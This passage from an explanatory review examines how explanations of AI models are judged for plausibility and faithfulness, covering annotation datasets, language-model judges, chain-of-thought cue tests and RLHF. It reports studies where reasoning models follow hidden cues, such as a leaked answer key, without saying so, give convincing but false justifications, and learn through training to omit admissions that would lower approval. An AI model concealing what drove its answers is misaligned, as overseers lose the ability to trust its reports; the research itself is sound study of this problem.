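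Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the task, which should leave the interpretation the same. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Each of $n$ rounds makes two such comparisons, one for each network, and $s$ counts how often the network's own variant is at least as close:

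$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks share an interpretation, neither variant should be consistently closer, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program. Networks from the same program had high scores. Networks from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, and sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01. On the task of choosing the right name, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with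 earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

The method could save a lot of work, because an explanation of a small model might also hold for a large one. But it can't show which explanation is right for either model. Using it also requires knowing which components play no part in the task, so a mistake about the circuit would affect the result. It measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it too relies on the assumption that linear relations are the ones that matter.

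### Faithful relative to a stated test

Faithfulness still rules out some explanations. Even in the tiny XOR network, 52 of the 56 formulas failed, and if a network holds only the first number and the sum of the other two, the claim that it adds the first two first is false. But "this algorithm is faithful to the network" is incomplete until the researcher says which maps, inputs and interventions the test allowed. The claim has almost no content if the maps were unrestricted. It is informative if the maps were linear, the match held on new kinds of input, and the same search scored low on a random network.

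Agreement under intervention may also leave part of an explanation undetermined. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, on the most general definition of causal abstraction, an exact match doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. A researcher could then be justified in saying which algorithm the network implements, but not which neurons implement it.

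When several explanations pass the tests, people still tend to settle on one. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research on people's preference for a single coherent story and a definite answer. Of the four formulas that fitted the XOR network, most readers would choose "A or B, but not both", because that is how a person would describe XOR. The tests gave no reason to prefer it to the other three, so these readers would be choosing it for its plausibility. A researcher who publishes that formula should also publish the others that passed.

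## How is plausibility measured?

Plausibility depends on the reader, so every measure of it relies on human judgement at some stage. The direct method is to show people an explanation and ask how convincing it is. A cheaper and more common method is to collect people's own reasons once and have a program compare explanations with those reasons. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most commonly measured of twelve criteria.

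### How people mark their reasons

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven collections of texts in which people marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. The texts include film reviews, reports of medical trials and claims to check against a source.

Annotators' instructions vary by dataset. In e-SNLI, for example, annotators see two sentences and the relation between them. If the second sentence follows from the first, they must highlight at least one word in the first. If the sentences contradict each other, they must highlight at least one word in each. If neither relation holds, they may highlight words only in the second.

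Annotators also differ in whether they mark just enough text to justify the answer or all the evidence. In the film reviews, the original annotators marked about 7.5% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for everything relevant in a sample of the reviews, annotators marked 19.1%.

HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three paid online workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three workers then highlighted words that could justify the label, on average 5.5 words in posts that average 23. Some of these workers had not labelled the post themselves, so they were justifying someone else's decision.

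### Scoring the overlap

Take the review "The film is warm and genuinely funny from start to finish". A person marks the four words "warm and genuinely funny". An explanation method marks the five words "and genuinely funny from start". Three words coincide. *Precision* is the share of the method's words that the person also marked, and *recall* is the share of the person's words that the method found. F1 combines the two, and overlap over union divides the shared words by all the words that either of them marked:

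$$P = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6, \qquad R = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.67, \qquad \frac{\text{overlap}}{\text{union}} = \frac{3}{4+5-3} = 0.5$$

Both ERASER and HateXplain use a second F1 score that counts whole passages instead of words. A passage counts as a match only if its overlap divided by its union is more than 0.5, so the method in this example gets no credit, because its ratio is 3/6. If the method had left out "start", the ratio would be 3/5 and the passage would count in full, although the F1 for words would rise only from 0.67 to 0.75. This rule helps explain why the methods that Mathew and colleagues tested scored between 0.36 and 0.51 for words but between 0.11 and 0.22 for passages.

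Many methods give every word a score instead of marking a few. To evaluate these methods, DeYoung and colleagues count the words that score above a cut-off as marked, lower the cut-off step by step, and summarise precision and recall over all the steps in one number. A perfect ranking gets 1, but a random ranking gets more than 0. On the film reviews, random scores got 0.26, LIME got 0.28 and attention got 0.42, so LIME's ranking was barely closer to the human marks than chance.

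### Rating written explanations

Explanations written in sentences can't be scored by counting marked words. Sun had people rate such explanations from 1 to 7 on several criteria. Coverage required an explanation to include every important point that contributes to the predicted label. Non-redundancy required it to be reasonable according to common sense as well as free of redundancy. Raters can't see what contributed to a model's prediction, so they might mark down a true explanation on both criteria if it credits Spielberg's name for a favourable verdict.

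A program can instead compare an explanation with one that a person wrote. The simplest comparisons count shared words, which can easily give misleading results. Suppose the person wrote "The reviewer praises the acting". "The critic liked the performances" gives the same reason but shares only the two uses of "the". "The reviewer praises the director" scores higher because it shares four of the five words, even though it gives a different reason.

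Researchers increasingly ask language models to do the rating. Recent studies suggest that these judges agree well with people on narrow questions:

- *RouterInterp* (2026) had two people and a language model give yes-or-no labels to the same examples. The model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other.
- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between people and judges, it was 0.86 for task accuracy and 0.75 for the quality of a description, but 0.48 for whether a plan to validate the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another about the plans.
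- *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) asked 12 people to rate 24 explanations of software failures. Judges matched them on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped someone act on it, but less well on brevity, about which the people were never unanimous.

Language-model judges do worse at predicting which explanation people will prefer. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people favoured explanations whose claims about the user's tastes and the recommender's workings couldn't have been correct, while the models preferred explanations based only on the user's history. Both rated longer texts higher. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) found that language models could tell that an explanation was better than none, but their ratings differed from people's on most measures. It concludes that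 they can't yet fully replace human raters. *Rule2Text* (2025) warns that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so a model is a poor judge of its own explanations.

A convincing explanation can also change a judge's view of the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone, but only 29.7% of the same answers with a plain justification. Their rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. On average, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't clearly change, so the explanations mainly made them more willing to accept any answer. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw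 explanations.

The test by Cai and colleagues shows that a judge's approval of an answer with an explanation is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Being swayed by a convincing text isn't necessarily a fault in a judge of plausibility, since people are swayed too. But Cai and colleagues didn't run the test on people, so it doesn't show whether the same texts would persuade them.

### What does an agreement score mean?

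A method can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. For the ERASER collections that DeYoung and colleagues checked, agreement between annotators (κ) was between 0.62 and 0.85. Some of these figures compare each annotator with the majority of a group that includes that annotator, which inflates agreement. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average annotator had an F1 of 0.62 against the majority, so a method that scored 0.62 there would be about as close to the majority as a typical person.

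In HateXplain, people often disagreed about the label itself, and for 919 posts the three workers chose three different labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a model on 1,922 posts, and the model disagreed with the official label on 597. Two researchers reviewed those 597 cases and judged 335 to be problematic, for example because a post labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only posts where the model disagreed with the label, so the share of problematic labels in the whole collection may be much lower. If a label is wrong, the highlights that justify it are a poor standard for judging explanations. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) nevertheless describes HateXplain as including the "ground truth of explainability".

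Several sets of words may each justify an answer. Suppose a method marks all the evidence in the film reviews, which is 19.1% of the text, and the original annotators marked 7.5% of the text, all of it within that evidence. The method's recall is 1, but because the annotators stopped before marking all the evidence, its precision is 7.5/19.1, or 0.39, and its F1 is 0.56.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, asked an expert to judge the passages marked by explanation methods directly. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. One legal expert marked the reasons in ten cases, and two explanation methods marked passages in the same cases. A second expert then judged whether each set of passages supported a violation and whether it was enough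 to infer one. A method can do well in this test with passages that the first expert never marked. However, an expert has to read every new set, whereas a program can reuse old marks.

Even perfect human marks only show why the label is right, and the model may have chosen it for other reasons. The rules for annotators can also make it impossible for a correct explanation to match the human marks. For example, if an e-SNLI model relies on a word in the first sentence to decide that two sentences are unrelated, a correct explanation has to mark that word, but the annotators weren't allowed to mark it.

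High agreement between an explanation and human reasons is a bad sign when the model is wrong. Mathew and colleagues show a post that people labelled hateful but BERT labelled only offensive. LIME's explanation of BERT's label highlighted several of the words that people had chosen as reasons for "hateful". A moderator who saw those sensible highlights would have less reason to suspect a mistake. Such agreement raises the average score over all predictions, so researchers should report scores for right and wrong predictions separately.

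An explanation that matches an expert's reasons may still fail to convince a layperson. An expert's marks on a brain scan may look arbitrary to a patient, who might find a bright heat map over the whole tumour more persuasive. In the recommender study, people believed claims that couldn't have been true, which no comparison with an expert's reasons would have predicted. Researchers who report a plausibility score should therefore say whose judgement it represents.

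### The argument against plausibility as a criterion

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* goes further and recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. It assumes that explanations are already reasonably faithful and examines what making them more plausible would add.

People might hope that plausible explanations make a model easier to understand, but implausible ones can do so too. The paper gives the example of a classifier that recognises a bee in a photograph by the flower. A heat map over the flower puzzles people, but adding text that describes the highlighted features makes the decision clear. The explanation is still implausible, because a flower is a bad reason to identify a bee. Rewarding only plausibility would therefore discourage other ways of making explanations understandable.

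Plausibility also does not show whether an explanation is true of the model. The paper argues that, for a given explanation, plausibility depends on human reasons and faithfulness depends on the model, so the two are independent. They may not be fully independent, because models learn from labels that people provide and may pick up some of the same reasons. But the argument is still a good reason not to use either score in place of the other.

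The paper's most serious charge is that plausible explanations make people accept an AI's answer. It offers indirect evidence from a reanalysis of a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans, saw an AI's answer with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They rated how well each map matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI's and 3.82 when it didn't. But a surgeon might also have rated a map highly because they had already reached the same diagnosis.

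If plausibility does lead people to accept answers, a person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only when plausibility is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The paper proves this for a simple setting in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or decides alone. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and a doctor in 70%, whichever cases the doctor takes on. If explanations of right and wrong answers are equally convincing, the doctor might accept 90% of each, and the team's accuracy is

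$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.79$$

That is better than the doctor's 0.7, but no rate of acceptance would raise the team above the 0.8 that the AI achieves alone. Now suppose the doctor accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones. The doctor then decides 8% of all cases where the AI was right and 12% where it was wrong, and the accuracy becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + (0.08 + 0.12) \times 0.7 = 0.86$$

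This is also why Jacovi and Goldberg's made-up heat map, which coloured sensible words only when the model was right, improved people's decisions. Real methods may not meet this condition. The paper cites earlier work that found no statistical difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions on two medical imaging tasks. However, the theorem assumes that the explanation alone determines whether people accept an answer, whereas doctors can also reject an answer because of what they see in the scan.

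Across 16 methods applied to the brain scans, those with higher average plausibility also produced more *misleading explanations*, meaning plausible explanations of wrong answers. This is partly true by definition, since an explanation had to be plausible to count as misleading. Even so, a developer who picks the method ranked most plausible could end up with more misleading explanations.

A plausibility score also depends on the quality of both the model and the explanation method. If a method correctly reports that a model relies on the flower, a low score penalises the method for the model's defect. When the paper compared 12 methods on brain and knee scans, their average plausibility on one task correlated only moderately with their average on the other, so a method's ranking may not hold for a new model.

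### Why measure it all the same?

These arguments are convincing against plausibility as a goal, but weaker against measuring it. Even an accurate explanation informs nobody if people can't follow it, and researchers can find this out only by involving people. But they should test whether people understand the explanation, not whether they find it plausible. Someone who understands that the classifier relied on the flower can predict that it will fail on a bee in flight, even if they think the flower is an absurd reason.

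The better reason to measure plausibility is to find models that are right for the wrong reasons. Palikhe and colleagues call for researchers to assess faithfulness and plausibility together. The toy film-review model classifies "Spielberg's film is wonderful" correctly, but a faithful one-word highlight has an F1 of 0 against an annotator's. An engineer who sorted the correct predictions by agreement between the two highlights would find this review near the bottom and could then delete the name to see whether the prediction changes.

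Low agreement with an annotator can reveal a problem in the model only if the explanation is faithful, because otherwise the explanation method may be at fault. Low agreement may also mean that the annotator chose one of several good reasons, or that the model has found a real pattern that people had missed. Researchers can therefore use the score to find cases to investigate, but not to determine what is wrong with them. The paper against plausibility accepts a similar use, in which researchers check how well plausibility tracks something they can verify, such as errors or known biases.

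Namazov and colleagues found that the passages the methods extracted from court cases scored well on faithfulness, but the model's reasons for predicting violations differed substantially from those of the legal experts. A lawyer who saw only the classifier's accuracy would have had no reason to check what it relied on.

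## Are convincing explanations usually faithful ones?

If convincing explanations were usually faithful, researchers could measure plausibility and skip the harder tests. Self-explanations are a good test of this because nearly all of them are convincing. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 self-explanations on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 for ordinary language models and 2.88 for models with extra training meant to align their explanations with their decisions. Because almost all the ratings are so high, they can't do much to separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

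In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that training has made language models' explanations plausible without making them faithful. Developers first train a model on trillions of words of human writing, including people's explanations of their own decisions, and then on human ratings, which favor replies that seem coherent to the rater. Neither step compares an explanation with the model's computation.

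This explains why self-explanations are convincing and why they aren't guaranteed to be faithful, but it doesn't show that they are usually unfaithful. A model may have picked up people's reasons along with their wording, in which case a human-sounding explanation would be true of it. However, some of the human explanations that models learn from probably didn't give their writers' real reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed that people often explain their decisions plausibly but inaccurately.

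### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

The most common test of a self-explanation adds a cue that shouldn't affect the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the answer changes to C, treat the cue as the cause.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

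The explanation is often the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes step by step before it answers. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design. In one version, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options so that the right answer always came first. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the effect of option order with the question of whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. With the options in one order, the model answered that it was, explaining that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it answered that it wasn't, explaining that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Either explanation could persuade someone who saw it alone, and neither mentions the order.

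Chen and colleagues used six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign that an explanation was complete.

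Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, some of them from early 2026. The models answered 498 academic questions with and without cues. Five written cues changed 10,276 answers, and Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the cue. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not have clearly higher rates. A second method searched for telltale phrases and used votes from three other models to classify the remaining cases.

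| Cue in favour of an option | Answers changed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt gives it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
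| Someone got it by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two figures for the professor probably differ so much because the second method accepts any passage like "the professor believes". It would count reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion but argues for C on other grounds, while a strict judge would not. The wording of the cues also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier study, and Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of disclosure and updates to the model may all have contributed. No single percentage can therefore measure how often models disclose what influenced them.

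Some apparent omissions may also be accidents. A model can change its answer for an unrelated reason and happen to choose the option that the cue favours. Young's sixth cue, which only moved the favoured option to position A, produced 186 switches to that option. If all of those were accidents, and accidents were equally common with the written cues, they would make up 29% of the cases in the table's first row and 6% of those in the last.

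The final answers mentioned the cue much less often than the reasoning did. In a rougher keyword count, an average of 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them only to select an option, and short answers leave out reasons of every kind. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the cue.

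Where a cue appears also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 models with cues about which option someone preferred. Fourteen of them more often followed a cue without mentioning it when the cue came from a software tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 3.6 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 22.9 for Qwen 3.5-4B. This matters in practice for models that search files or websites, because users may never see the text those tools return.

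### Can reasoning be faithful if it leaves out the cue?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to write an argument for C, and the argument then leads it to answer C. The reasoning is incomplete but not false, because the argument is a real cause of the answer. It would still mislead anyone who asked why the model chose C over B, since the model would have chosen B without the professor's opinion.

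An experimenter can test whether a model's stated reasoning affected its answer. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the model gives the same answer regardless, the answer probably didn't depend on what they removed or changed. The results varied a lot from task to task.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which compares how important reasoning steps seem with how important they are, combines the two kinds of test. The cue changed the model's answer on 58 of 100 sampled questions. On 37 others the model had already given the suggested answer, and on the remaining 5 it did not follow the cue. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that mattered, even on the 37 questions where the model had already given the suggested answer. The usual cue test would have missed those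 37 because it covers only changed answers.

The objection is correct that an unmentioned cue doesn't prove the written argument had no effect on the answer. But if the cue also makes the answer depend less on the written steps, as it did here, the argument often won't have produced the answer.

### A correlation between the two scores

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, scored explanations for faithfulness and plausibility and compared the results. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each in a basic version and a version trained further as a chat assistant. The comparison covers the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and ComVE, a task in which the model recognises statements that contradict common sense.

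Their faithfulness score uses *activation patching*, which copies activations between runs, as interchange interventions do:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its activations.
2. Replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run it again.
3. Repeat the second run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, and record how much this raises the probability of the original answer.
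4. Do the same for the probability of the original explanation.

This gives two tables of effects, $C_a$ for the answer and $C_e$ for the explanation, with one number for each layer and position in the text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\text{causal faithfulness} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a \rVert \, \lVert C_e \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations in the same proportions, and about 0 if the two patterns of dependence are unrelated.

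An explanation can get a high score and still be false. A model might write "The director's name didn't affect the verdict" when it did. That sentence could depend heavily on the activations for the name, just as the verdict did, and so get a high score.

GPT-4o scored each explanation's plausibility by comparing it with human-written ones and rating its own agreement with six statements about the explanation, such as "This is a good explanation". Each rating was −1, 0 or 1, so the total could range from −6 to 6. One statement was that the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making. GPT-4o could only guess at that, so the plausibility score includes a guess about faithfulness.

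The two scores were positively correlated on both tasks, more strongly on ComVE. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample. They tested 100 examples per task, but the correlation is across models, so each task has six data points.

More capable models may write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, which could explain the result. In the published figures, the correlation between causal faithfulness and accuracy is 0.98 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on ComVE. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) likewise found that larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations, across 75 models and every measure they considered.

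Even if stronger models give explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, plausibility can be weak evidence that any one explanation is faithful. Imagine a weak model whose explanations are convincing 60% of the time and faithful 40% of the time, and a strong model with rates of 95% and 80%. Within each model, the two properties are unrelated. If the models contribute equal numbers of explanations, 60% of all the explanations are faithful, compared with 65% of the convincing ones. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote an explanation therefore learns a little from finding it convincing. Once the reader knows it came from the strong model, the chance that it is faithful is 80% whether or not it is convincing.

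The choice of faithfulness measure also matters. The largest chat model had the highest causal faithfulness on ComVE but the second lowest score on an older measure, which compares SHAP values for the answer and the explanation. The correlation with plausibility might disappear under the older measure.

### Explanations that help to predict a model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which judges explanations by how much they help an observer predict a model, offers better news. In one of its tests, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's answer for another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

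$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predictors. Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

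A plausible explanation might help simply by reminding the predictor of medical facts. To test this, the study also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information specific to the model.

If explanations help people guess a model's predictions, that is only limited evidence that the explanations report what caused those predictions. Suppose a model predicts income from occupation alone, but its explanations cite education. When occupation and education change together, the false explanation still leads people to the right guess. It fails when only one of them changes, so how much the explanations improve people's guesses depends partly on the mix of cases.

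An explanation could also state the model's general opinions without reporting what drove a particular answer. A doctor who has forgotten how she reached a diagnosis can still help a colleague predict her next one by telling him what she believes about heart disease. The study concludes that models have privileged access to information about themselves, but the advantage over other models could also arise because the same weights produce both the opinions and the answers.

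Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were what the study calls highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the small Qwen 3 0.6B and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the men died again. The principle sounds reasonable, but a reader who believed it would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would do nothing in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

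Most misleading explanations, however, were unrelated to sex or race. When models predicted income, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex or race made no difference. The study suggests that models' explanations are misleading mainly about how the models use the features that matter most to the task.

### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

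Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" but doubt that existing tests can show whether they are faithful. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its answer, so an experimenter may attribute a change to a cue when any edit would have caused it. A model may also ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. Some models still assign a sentiment to a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one. Artificial edits can also make the model refuse to answer, or contain patterns that it exploits.

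Better controls would deal with the first two problems. An experimenter can ask each question many times, sometimes with the cue and sometimes with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the model answers C in 45% of runs with the professor cue and 5% with the irrelevant sentence, the cue accounts for about 40 percentage points. As Herrewijnen and colleagues accept, the third problem is partly a finding about faithfulness, because an explanation that credits the deleted words has failed an erasure test.

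They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. The comparison with explanations by other models is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but doesn't refute it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different objection, that cue tests will stop working because better models won't follow the cues. The models in Young's study still followed cues, at average rates from 20.2% to 44.6%. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest, had the highest rate.

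### The wrong story from the right text

People can misunderstand how a model uses its written reasoning, even when the model does use it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people to identify which earlier sentence in a chain of thought had influenced a later one. The texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solving easy arithmetic problems. To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later one again. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed.

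In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the earlier sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead started to write about what it should find first. A reader might well have chosen the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting it made no difference, perhaps because the question itself states the length.

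Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, and none scored above 48%. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. People who already knew about reasoning texts did no better. Participants averaged 20.9% for Qwen-3, which is below chance, and 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

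This test is narrow because deleting "let me break this down" changes what the model writes next but may not change the solution, which most readers care more about. Readers might do better on harder problems, where the model needs its intermediate results. Still, the people in this study agreed with one another far more than with the model, as one would expect if they relied on how human arguments usually go.

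People's ratings of reasoning texts seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any stated answer from one model's chain of thought and gave the rest to other models. On medical calculations, this raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%, though some of the shared answers were wrong. Fifteen researchers in computing and healthcare preferred the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement, and agreement predicted their ratings better than accuracy did. Pal and colleagues compared only four kinds of reasoning and didn't measure faithfulness. Their result suggests that people like reasoning that leads clearly to a conclusion, but reasoning can do that even when the conclusion is wrong or the model reached it another way.

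### When a convincing explanation is evidence

Finding an explanation convincing is evidence that it is faithful only if unfaithful explanations are convincing less often than faithful ones. This can be true of a mixed collection of explanations from strong and weak models, like the imaginary pile above. It can also be true when there are few ways to reach the answer. If a model can't multiply two long numbers without writing out the steps, a correct written multiplication probably shows how it got the product.

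For most self-explanations from one capable model, people find faithful and unfaithful ones convincing at rates too similar to help tell them apart. Suppose 70% of the model's explanations are faithful, and people find 98% of the faithful ones and 96% of the unfaithful ones convincing. A convincing explanation then has a 70.4% chance of being faithful, compared with 70% before anyone read it.

Plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness when something other than the stated reasons may have determined the answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer key in the prompt. A model trained on human text is likely to give a respectable argument for whichever option it picks, as happened with both answers about David Silva. An unflattering explanation may deserve more trust. Human text contains far fewer sentences like "I chose C because the stolen answer key says so", so a model is less likely to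 write one when it is false. The model may still have mentioned the key without relying on it, so an experimenter should remove the key and see whether the answer changes.

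## What happens when explanations are optimised for human approval?

Developers often use people's judgements to decide which explanations a system produces. This can further weaken the link between plausibility and faithfulness.

One way to use these judgements is to train a system on human rationales, so that it marks the same words as people. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* points out that the effect depends on which part of the system the training can change. If training adjusts only the classifier, the classifier may learn to rely on the same features as people. The toy film-review model, which gives 3 points for "Spielberg" and 1 for "wonderful", might end up giving the name less weight, so an explanation that credits "wonderful" would be closer to the truth. If training adjusts only the explainer, the classifier still gives 3 points for "Spielberg",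 but the explainer learns to omit the name.

A developer can also try several explanation methods and keep the one users rate highest. The same paper cites a study in which 8 of 25 machine-learning practitioners chose a method by its plausibility.

Language models are optimised for human approval through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's responses, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the first model so that its responses get higher predicted scores. If a response includes an explanation, the score covers that too. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that the reward model receives only the text, so it can't check whether the explanation matches how the first model reached its answer.

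### Keeping the most convincing of 16

Selecting for plausibility doesn't have to make explanations less faithful. Suppose that plausibility $P$ and faithfulness $F$ are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve), with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.3. Then

$$F = 0.3\,P + \sqrt{1-0.3^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random variation unrelated to $P$. An explanation that is one standard deviation more plausible than average is 0.3 standard deviations more faithful, on average.

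Suppose plausibility and faithfulness both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3, and a developer generates 16 explanations and keeps the most plausible. On average, the chosen explanation is about 1.77 standard deviations more plausible than the average candidate, but only 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations more faithful. Anyone who took its plausibility as a measure of its faithfulness would therefore overestimate its faithfulness by an average of 1.24 standard deviations. About 29% of explanations chosen this way are less faithful than the average candidate. Choosing from 100 candidates widens the gap, because plausibility rises by 2.51 standard deviations and faithfulness by only 0.75.

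Faithfulness rises in this example because the correlation is positive and does not change with the number of candidates. It can fall if raters mark down explanations that give the true reason. Suppose a model always uses a forbidden source, 8 of its 16 explanations admit this, and an admission lowers plausibility by one standard deviation. If the two groups of explanations are otherwise equally plausible on average, the most plausible explanation contains an admission only about 12% of the time. Training the model on explanations selected this way would make admissions rarer among the next 16 candidates.

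Faithfulness can also fall if training produces explanations unlike those for which the correlation between approval and faithfulness held. Among ordinary explanations, an exact quotation may be a sign that the model used the quoted passage. A model that learns to invent quotations can win the same approval without having used the passage. Choosing among 16 samples from an unchanged model carries less of this risk, because the model could have written any of them anyway. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, connect the problem to Goodhart's law, by which human approval becomes a less accurate measure once training targets it.

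### Explanations designed to win trust

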